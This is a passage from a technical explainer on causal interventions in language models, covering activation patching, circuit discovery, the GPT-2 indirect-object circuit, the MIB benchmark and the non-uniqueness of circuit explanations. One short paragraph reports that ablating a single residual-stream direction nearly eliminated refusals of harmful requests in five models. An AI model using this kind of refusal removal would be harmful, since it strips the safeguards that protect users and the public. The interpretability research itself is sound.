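For a worked case, suppose that a set of units truly succeeds 94% of the time and the threshold is 90%. The closest rival is a set that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. Each success is slight evidence for 94% over 90%, and each failure is stronger evidence against it. On average,

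D\* = 0.94 · ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · ln(0.06/0.10) = 0.04088 − 0.03065 = 0.01023

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is 2.996, and dividing that by 0.01023 gives about 293 trials. In one of the recurrent networks, the team's procedure needed four to five times the minimum, partly because it had to search among 42 candidate sets.

| True success rate of the best set | Gap to the 90% threshold | Minimum number of trials | Trials actually needed (median) |
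|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |

Halving the gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. This also holds in the GPT-2 models. Confirming that two heads suffice at the 90% threshold took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and 72,728 for seed 343, whose best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time.

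Researchers more often test many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report any that clears the threshold. This is risky near the threshold because the best candidate's score is partly due to luck. Claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still passed 16% of the time with 2,000.

The largest experiment covered seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the live trials, the team registered claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" and predicted how many interventions each test would need. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. A pilot had already picked out sets of heads that seemed to clear the threshold, which makes this success rate less impressive. The accuracy of the predictions is more informative. 89% of the intervention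 counts fell within the predicted range, so researchers can estimate in advance how many interventions such a test will need.

Three Qwen2.5 models all scored at least 99.9% on naming a country's capital, but their circuits differed in size. The circuit consisted of exactly three heads in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, two in the 1.5-billion and three in the 3-billion. Showing that three heads suffice required finding only one set that works, which took 100 interventions in each of the two models with three-head circuits. To show that no pair suffices, every pair had to be ruled out, which took about 114,000 interventions in the 0.5-billion model and 331,000 in the 3-billion.

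Removing one direction from the residual stream of five models reduced their refusal rates on harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. However, a reply counted as a refusal only if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens, so a garbled reply would count as a non-refusal. The result does not show what else the removal damaged.

### When behaviour decides between mechanisms

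Information distance applies to behavioural tests too. If two candidate mechanisms give different outputs for some input, running the model on that input provides evidence for one over the other without inspecting the model's internals.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a training set in which every example has the form f(y − 2, y + 2) = y, such as f(3, 7) = 5. The rules "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every example, so no test drawn from the same distribution can separate them. An input such as f(17, 5) separates them because the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of such inputs and the second on 34.7%. The team used several random seeds, so these figures don't show whether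 a single model mixes the rules or different runs learn different ones.

A classic case from language is HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. As in SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large dataset for this task, were using a lexical-overlap heuristic, answering "yes" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The heuristic works well on MNLI, where 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. But a model that relies on it will make predictable errors, such as accepting that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors".

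HANS contains 30,000 template-generated sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs, so the correct answer is "yes" for those and "no" for the rest. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, and all four were nearly perfect when the answer was "yes". When it was "no", accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. Difficulty doesn't explain this gap, because crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, with 75% and 77%, though they found HANS harder than MNLI.

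BERT scored 0% on sentences where the subject and object are swapped, so it was not judging those sentences by who did what to whom. It is less clear what BERT did instead, and McCoy and colleagues say only that the models' behaviour is "consistent with" the heuristics. This caution is justified because BERT scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where a model that strictly followed the overlap heuristic would score zero. Every pair in HANS also has full overlap, so the test set can't by itself distinguish reliance on overlap from reliance on another property its sentences share, such as simplicity.

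Later models show the same pattern in a milder form if they learn the task from MNLI. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on part of MNLI. Both scored above 90% on MNLI and above 99% on the "yes" half of HANS, but only 39.2% and 45.1%, respectively, on the "no" half. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned baseline models answered "yes" to 94.7% of HANS items. These results come from small models fine-tuned on one dataset, so they don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do if asked the question without fine-tuning.

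### Why failure does not prove absence

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. People who know the grammar of their language still lose track of long sentences and make slips of the tongue. A similar distinction may be useful for language models. A behavioural failure shows that a model did not use a capability under the test conditions, but the model may still have it.

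After training on MNLI, BERT scored 0% on HANS examples that swap the subject and object. Goldberg had earlier found that the same pretrained model did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT probably had this information, but that training on MNLI had not taught it how to use it for inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT did very well on HANS.

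The retraining result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because BERT might have learned something new from the added examples, or merely learned their templates. To check, the team held some sentence types out of training. BERT did well on some of them but scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct answer was "yes", probably because the remaining passives in the training data all had the answer "no".

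An intervention can give more direct evidence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in an older type of network. They used a probe to find activations that encoded whether the subject was singular or plural. When the network chose the wrong verb form, they shifted these activations towards the correct value, and accuracy improved. The network could evidently use information about grammatical number to choose a verb, and at least some of its errors came from encoding the wrong number.

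Millière lists other reasons why a score can understate what a model can do. Testers may extract the answer in an unsuitable way, or give the model worse conditions than the people they compare it with. Several circuits may also have competing effects on the output. In Yang and Wang's engineering problems, the answer format made Opus 5's score greatly understate what it could do.

A model's defenders can abuse this distinction by blaming every failure on performance. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, point out that such explanations need independent support, which researchers rarely provide even for humans. A defender should name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds. Until then, the failure counts against the claim that the model has the capability, though it doesn't refute it.

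### Do we need to look inside?

Millière and Buckner argue that serious research on what language models can do has to go beyond behavioural evaluation. Their practical objections to benchmarks are that models reach the top of the scale too quickly to be compared, developers optimise for the score, and test items leak into training data. Their deeper objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A psychologist who infers an ability from a child's test score relies on background knowledge about how children arrive at such answers. A language model may have reached the same score in another way, so the inference needs a new justification.

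In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner propose memorisation as the null hypothesis when a language model does well on a standard test, the explanation to reject before crediting the model with an ability. Their example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard stories about false beliefs, which were almost certainly in its training data. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the need to reason about beliefs, and the model's performance dropped sharply.

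Probing does not fill the gap, in their view. They hold that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. An ordinary probe tests only the first condition, and testing the second requires an intervention.

This argument strongly supports using interventions when the claim is about mechanism. It is a weaker argument against behavioural testing in general, because Ullman's altered stories were themselves a behavioural test, and they exposed the weakness of Kosinski's result without anyone examining GPT-3's internals. Before turning to interventions, a researcher should ask whether the rival explanations predict different answers to a question nobody has yet asked the model.

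Many people who use a model do not need to know its mechanism. A restaurant chain that wants to sort its reviews needs the model's error rate on reviews like its own, which it can estimate from a correctly labelled random sample. It does not need to know whether attention heads or an MLP block reverses the sentiment. Behavioural tests also work on any system. McCoy and colleagues note that HANS could evaluate a program of hand-written rules as easily as a neural network, and a tester can run it on a commercial model whose activations are not available.

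If the chain begins to receive reviews unlike those in its sample, knowledge of the mechanism might help to predict which of them the model will misread. But researchers run interventions, like behavioural tests, on a limited set of prompts, and He and colleagues stress that a model has too many possible prompts for anyone to try them all, even when every activation is open to view. If an experiment shows that certain heads handle negation in short reviews written from a template, researchers still have to check whether the same heads handle it in long, rambling ones.

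## How to run a causal intervention

To test whether a few heads in the restaurant-review model handle negation, an experimenter has to choose a hypothesis, a pair of inputs, a component, a replacement value, an output measure and a baseline, in roughly that order. Different choices can lead experimenters to different heads for the same behaviour in the same model, so a write-up should state all six.

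### The hypothesis

"These heads handle negation" does not predict the output of any particular run. A small algorithm with named variables does:

1. Work out whether the sentence negates its verb (call this N) and whether the verb is positive or negative (V).
2. If N is "yes", answer with the opposite of V. Otherwise, answer with V.

The experimenter can now claim that the heads' output plays the role of N. If it does, replacing that output with the heads' output for a sentence without a negation should make the model answer as though "not" were missing but still read the verb correctly. The algorithm is crude, since "I didn't hate the food" isn't really praise, but it makes definite predictions about a model that has only two labels.

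### The input pair

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the experimenter saves its activations. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer. For the patched run, the experimenter gives the model the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with its saved activation from the clean run. If the answer moves towards the clean answer, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

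The choice of prompts determines which components activation patching locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version locates components that deal with the language. Components that respond only to what the two prompts share behave the same way in both runs, so patching them changes nothing.

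An input pair is a contrast set with two items, and a careless edit can lead the experimenter to the wrong variable. For example, "I did not love the food" and "I did really hate the food" differ in both the negation N and the verb V. Heads that only read the verb can therefore also change the answer, and the experimenter may mistake them for negation heads. Nanda's guide *Attribution patching* recommends prompts that differ in one key detail and an output measure that captures that detail.

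"I did not love the food" is better paired with "I did really love the food" than with "I loved the food". Only one word changes and, if each word is one token, every other word keeps its position. In "I loved the food", the fourth word is "food", so patching position by position would replace the activation for "food" with the one for "love". "Really" also adds emphasis, so it is worth repeating the experiment with "I did also love the food".

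Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of prompt edit affects patching results in GPT-2 small. The model's task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the second "John", patching detected one of the three. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of patching detected all three.

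### The component

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces of the model. An experimenter might first patch the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. If patching at "not" restores the answer only in early layers, and patching at the last token does so only in late ones, something in the layers between moves the information from "not" to the last token. The experimenter can then patch the heads and MLP blocks in those layers individually.

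Patching a head affects everything downstream of it. In path patching, the experimenter changes only what one component passes to another, and every other recipient gets the original activation. Path patching could help settle the dispute over whether the negation heads reverse the sentiment themselves or pass "not" to an MLP block that does so. If patching the heads no longer has an effect when the MLP block still receives their original activation, the heads work through that block.

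Testing components one at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of changing one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda patched groups of neighbouring MLP blocks together, and the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. They attribute such a result to the whole group, and it does not show that any single layer is responsible.

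### The replacement value

An experimenter who only wants to remove a component's contribution can ablate the component without a second prompt. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) reports no consensus on what to put in the component's place.

| Replacement | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Needs no other data | Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the usual average |
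| Mean over a set of prompts | Keeps whatever is constant across the set | The average may match no real sentence |
| Activation from another prompt (resampling) | A value the component really produces | Needs a well-built pair |
| Activation from a run with random noise added to the input | Needs no second prompt | The noise may disrupt the model in unrelated ways |

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs, so it removes only information that varies across that set. If the experimenter averages the heads' output over negated reviews alone, the average still encodes the negation, and the ablation may have no effect even if the heads handle negation. The set therefore has to include reviews without negation.

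Adding random noise to the input has been less reliable than swapping words. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise made the MLP blocks around layer 16 look especially important. Swapping in the name of another landmark or person largely removed this effect. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. In GPT-2 small, the three name-copying heads normally gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. After a name swap, they attended as strongly as before, but to the other name. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words whenever possible.

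### Necessity and sufficiency

The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a two-component example that neither result implies the other.

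| What the model needs | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | The answer stays wrong | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B | The answer recovers | The answer survives |

In the first row, A carries information the model needs, but restoring A alone leaves the output unchanged because B is still corrupted. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, is therefore too quick to conclude that the relevant information was elsewhere if a clean patch leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter should run the patch in both directions.

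A component that is "sufficient" in this sense may also depend on other components, because the rest of the network keeps running. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean value brings back "Prize", because that value already reflects the information the head copied.

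To show that a circuit is sufficient on its own, the experimenter has to ablate everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives.

### The output measure and the baseline

For every possible next token, a language model computes a score called a logit, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Suppose that logit("negative") − logit("positive") is 3.0 for the clean prompt, "I did not love the food", and −2.0 for the corrupted prompt, "I did really love the food". With the heads' clean output patched in, it is 1.5. The normalised patching effect is

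effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.7

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The same run gives different values on other measures. For the probabilities below, the two labels are the only possible answers.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
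| Logit difference | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| Probability of "negative" | 95.3% | 11.9% | 81.8% | 0.84 |
| Is the answer "negative"? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Both guides favour the logit difference for exploration. It measures partial effects and ignores components that raise both answers equally. It also suits the way a transformer adds up contributions in the residual stream, whereas the change in probability from the same contribution depends on the starting logit difference. For example, a component that adds 1.5 to the logit difference raises the probability of "negative" by 26 points if the difference was −2.0, but by only 14 points if it was 1.5.

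Measuring probability can also fail to reveal components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch could hardly lower it further, and they detected only one of the two heads using probability. They detected both using the logit difference.

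Accuracy changes only when the answer flips, so it misses smaller effects and makes the component that flipped the answer look responsible for the whole change. It is better suited to a final check of whether the circuit gets the answer right.

An effect of 0.7 means that restoring this activation moved the logit difference 70% of the way from the corrupted value to the clean one, for this pair of prompts. It is not the heads' share of the computation, because the effects of patching different activations separately need not add up to 1. If several heads carry the same information, patching any one of them can have a large effect even though none is necessary, as *How to think about activation patching* warns. An average of 0.7 over many pairs could mean that the patch restores about 70% of the difference in every pair, or that it restores seven pairs in ten completely and leaves the others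 unchanged.

Damage alone can also produce a large effect. If a patch makes the model indifferent between the two labels, the logit difference is 0 and the effect is (0 + 2.0) / 5.0 = 0.4, although the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the individual answers, since the logit difference can increase either because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's falls. The experimenter should also patch other heads from the same layers, and use scrambled activations as a control, to see how large an effect arises without information about negation.

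### Testing an algorithm

An interchange intervention, as in He and colleagues' parity experiment, uses a patch to test whether an activation plays the role of a particular variable in an algorithm. The experimenter makes the same swap in both the algorithm and the model, then checks whether their outputs agree.

The base sentence is "I did not love the food", and both the model and the algorithm answer "negative". The table gives the model's expected answer after the experimenter replaces the heads' output with their output on a donor sentence.

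| Donor sentence | If the heads carry N | If they carry V | If they carry the final answer | If they play no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I did really love the food" | positive | negative | positive | negative |
| "I did really hate the food" | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| "I did not hate the food" | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| "I did not enjoy the soup" | negative | negative | negative | negative |

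Patching from the first donor can't distinguish heads that carry the negation from heads that only hold the finished answer, and patching from the second can't distinguish negation from the verb. Together, the four donors separate all the accounts. The second is especially useful for testing the finished-answer account because the model answers "negative" to both base and donor, so only changing a variable inside the computation should produce "positive".

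Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which model and algorithm agree. For a set D of pairs, each with a base b and a donor c, with M the model, A the algorithm and h the heads' output,

interchange accuracy = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[M(b; h ← h(c)) = A(b; N ← N(c))]

The arrow means "set to the value from the donor", and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are the same. If the heads carry N, accuracy on the four donors is 100%. Under each of the other three accounts it is 50%, so a score of 50% is no evidence for the hypothesis. Experimenters should report accuracy separately for the pairs on which the algorithm predicts a change, since irrelevant heads would score zero on those.

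If the model's output matches the algorithm's after every swap, for all inputs and variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, a simpler description with the same causal structure. Experimenters can usually test only a sample of inputs and some of the variables, but the test is still stricter than a behavioural one. According to a tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab, a model can have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect interchange accuracy, because it solves the task in a way that does not match the algorithm.

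The most convincing predictions are answers that neither prompt would normally produce. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The base prompt is 17 + 25, and the donor prompt is 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If the experimenter has found the activation that holds the carry, replacing it with the donor's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

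### Variables spread over many neurons

Swapping whole activation vectors can replace several variables at once. Suppose two neurons store N + V and N − V, where N is 1 for a negated sentence and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 for a positive verb and −1 for a negative one. For "I did not love the food" they hold (2, 0), and for "I did really hate the food" they hold (−1, 1). Swapping both values from the second sentence into the first replaces V as well as N. Swapping in only the first value gives (−1, 0), which corresponds to no sentence.

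What the experimenter needs to swap is the sum of the two neurons, which depends only on N, while keeping their difference, which depends only on V. The result is (1, −1), exactly the values for "I did really love the food". The sum corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For a direction u of length 1, with h_b and h_c the activations for base and donor, the general formula is

h_new = h_b + (u · h_c − u · h_b) u

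In a real model nobody knows u in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. DAS starts from one or more random directions at right angles to each other and adjusts them, keeping the model's weights fixed, until swaps along them produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because the search optimises the same score that serves as evidence, the experimenter has to measure interchange accuracy on pairs not used in training.

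### A full case: GPT-2 small and the two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study that combines these steps. It examines how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the sentences about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The paper proposes a three-step algorithm: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

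The team corrupted a sentence by replacing its names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but leaves no repeated name. They then used path patching to work backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 contributed most directly to the right answer, and these heads attended strongly to "Mary". The team called them name movers because they copy whatever name they attend to.

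The team next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". Patching pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which the team called S-inhibition heads. Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to "John". In earlier layers, the team found heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before.

Those early heads could have been passing on either which name was repeated or where it first occurred, so the team used different donors to separate the two. Patching the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference. Donors that changed the position signal had at least 88% of that effect, and donors with another repeated name in the same position had less than 8%. The heads therefore mainly pass on the position. A donor that changed both the name and the position could not have shown this.

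The full circuit has 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to remove heads and tested the circuit against three criteria. In their notation, F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model and C is the circuit.

- **Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit alone does as well as the model. The gap |F(M) − F(C)| was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.
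- **Completeness** asks whether circuit and model still match after the same heads are missing from both. For any set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09.
- **Minimality** asks whether every head matters. For each one, the team found a set of other heads to remove such that removing this head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

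The completeness failure is serious, since 3.09 is 87% of the model's original logit difference. A faithfulness test would not have revealed it. A smaller circuit that left out two classes of heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, yet even random removals showed that it was incomplete. One reason is that backup heads take over when the name movers are missing. The team measured the 87% with all the MLP blocks running. With every MLP block after the first removed, the model could not do the task.

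He and colleagues found that three heads suffice for this task in the same model, while Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26. These results are compatible because the tests were different. He and colleagues tested whether the three heads could transfer a donor's answer while all the others kept running, whereas Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit could produce the answer with the other heads ablated. The three heads are in layers 7 and 8, so they may well be S-inhibition heads.

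The team also used the circuit to predict a behavioural failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase.

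GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) tested this circuit and two others in six models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. It found that architecture predicted the shape of a model's circuits more reliably than size did. Frontier models are much larger than any of these.

### Which methods work best

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same tasks, models and input pairs. One half scores methods for finding circuits. Its measure of faithfulness has the same form as the normalised patching effect:

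f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Each method proposes circuits of several sizes, and the circuit–model distance is the average of |1 − f| across sizes, so 0 is best. The table below gives this distance for some of the methods. An edge is a connection between two components. The last two rows come from a public competition on the benchmark, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

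| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of edges, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Attribution patching of edges, input pairs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same with integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
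| Attribution patching of whole components, input pairs | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Average of four methods (2025 competition) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Only edges with a stable effect (2025 competition) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Patching every edge separately takes one run per edge, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by treating the model as approximately linear, and integrated gradients improve the estimate by taking several small steps. In Mueller and colleagues' original comparison, the version with integrated gradients on the inputs performed best on average. It even outperformed exact patching in Qwen, perhaps because exact patching is slow and was run on fewer examples, or because the effects of single edges don't predict what happens when many are removed at once.

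Input pairs also beat mean ablation, but the benchmark itself scores circuits by ablating with input pairs, which favours methods that do the same.

The competition produced no clear winner. On a second measure, which rewards circuits for favouring the right answer, the average of four methods scored 2.43 for names in GPT-2 small. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so a score above 1 can come from leaving out components that work against the right answer. The measure is useful for finding what helps performance, but a poor guide to how the whole model works.

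The other half of MIB scores methods for finding variables. The figures below are interchange accuracies (%) in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Method | Position of the right option | Carrying the one | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 46 | 35 | 53 |
| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder | 58 | 38 | 64 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 47 | 68 |
| DAS | 77 | 54 | 75 |
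| DAS with a simple non-linear step (2025 competition) | – | 53 | 84 |
| DAS with a small neural network (2025 competition) | 81 | – | 83 |

DAS did best among the original methods, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. In the best layer, DAS reached 91% for the position of the correct option but only 65% for the carry in addition. We can't tell from the score whether DAS failed to find the carry or the model doesn't add in quite that way.

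The non-linear versions improved on DAS by 8 or 9 points for continents, but the one tested on the carry did no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough search can find almost any variable, including one the model does not contain, because the search itself learns to compute it. They ask for more controls before anyone treats such a score as a discovery about the model.

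*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks like MIB test whether a method finds the right components, but people still largely have to work out what each component does. In the GPT-2 study, this required separate experiments for each class of heads.

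## Has the intervention found the only mechanism, or one of several?

Suppose an experimenter ablates all but three heads of the restaurant-review model, and the model still labels negated reviews correctly. A colleague then gets the same result with three different heads. Both results can be right, since a model may contain several circuits that can each handle negation. The first experimenter can still say that the original three heads are sufficient for negation, but not that they are the model's only negation circuit.

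Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no rival explanation passes the same tests. He and colleagues compared separately trained networks that were equally accurate, but the same problem can arise within a single network with fixed weights.

### Every explanation of a small network

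Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search completely. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute, much as Wang and colleagues did for the two names. In "what-then-where", researchers write down an algorithm and then search the activations for its variables, usually with interchange interventions.

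For the first strategy, the team ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

The same activations can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher will say that it computes OR if they count any activation of at least 1 as "on", or AND if they count only 2. Similar choices arise for other neurons in a circuit, so the number of possible interpretations multiplies.

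For the second strategy, the team tested two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then combines them. The other computes "A without B" and "B without A", then checks whether either is true. The team found 159 mappings of these algorithms onto the network with 100% interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Even a perfect score was therefore not enough to determine which algorithm the network used or where.

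When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports more equivalent circuits in wider networks and only a weak link between sparsity and uniqueness.

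These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues did not require every part of a circuit to be necessary, so a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two. But the two XOR algorithms do differ, and a stricter count would not remove that conflict.

### Do rare words have their own circuit?

Language models are much larger than these networks but also have to perform far more tasks, so the toy results could mislead in either direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, so after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is D.

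The team drew the words from four frequency bands, based on Pythia's training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they extracted a circuit from each of three fresh samples, which gave 75 circuits. The extraction algorithm starts with the whole model and tests one edge at a time. It removes an edge if replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt hardly changes the output.

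The circuits seemed to specialise. In every model, circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger. These differences suggest, but do not establish, that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

To check, the team ran a transfer test. They added the edges found in only one condition to the edges common to all five, and measured how much accuracy improved. If the added edges did something that only rare words need, they should help mainly with rare words. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

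| Model | Gain on the edges' own condition | Gain on the other conditions | Gain from the same number of random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia 160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia 410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The supposedly specialised edges helped almost as much with words from other bands. Interchange interventions gave similar results. In the four larger models, patching in an activation from another band made the model give the donor's answer at least 94% of the time, and donors from the same band did at most a fraction of a percentage point better.

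Much of the difference between circuits was noise. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples. Redundant edges can produce this result. Suppose two edges carry the same information. The algorithm finds that whichever edge it tests first has little effect, so it removes that edge and then has to keep the other. Even when the order is fixed, small differences between samples can decide which edge falls below the threshold.

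The transfer test worked because the team evaluated circuits edge by edge. Most studies use what Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. If a circuit includes one edge from a head, the experimenter leaves all of that head's outgoing edges intact, including those the algorithm removed. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy was about 12% when only the edges common to all conditions were intact. Source-level evaluation raised it by 85 points, which would have left the band-specific edges almost no room to improve accuracy on any band.

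A pipeline that finds no specialisation may be unable to detect it, so the team also tested theirs on models known to have it. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The pipeline then found that edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the word-frequency result more credible, although two unrelated rules are much easier to tell apart than two slightly different ways of copying.

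The complete circuits are still not fully interchangeable. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits extracted from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. On that account, the smaller circuits are less complete versions of the same mechanism. The study could not detect specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

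Finding several circuits does not show that the model has several mechanisms. The differences between them may come from the extraction algorithm, from several subgraphs that capture the same computation, or from independent pathways in the model. Makou and colleagues find direct support for the first two explanations, but their evidence on the third is inconclusive.

### Backups and self-repair

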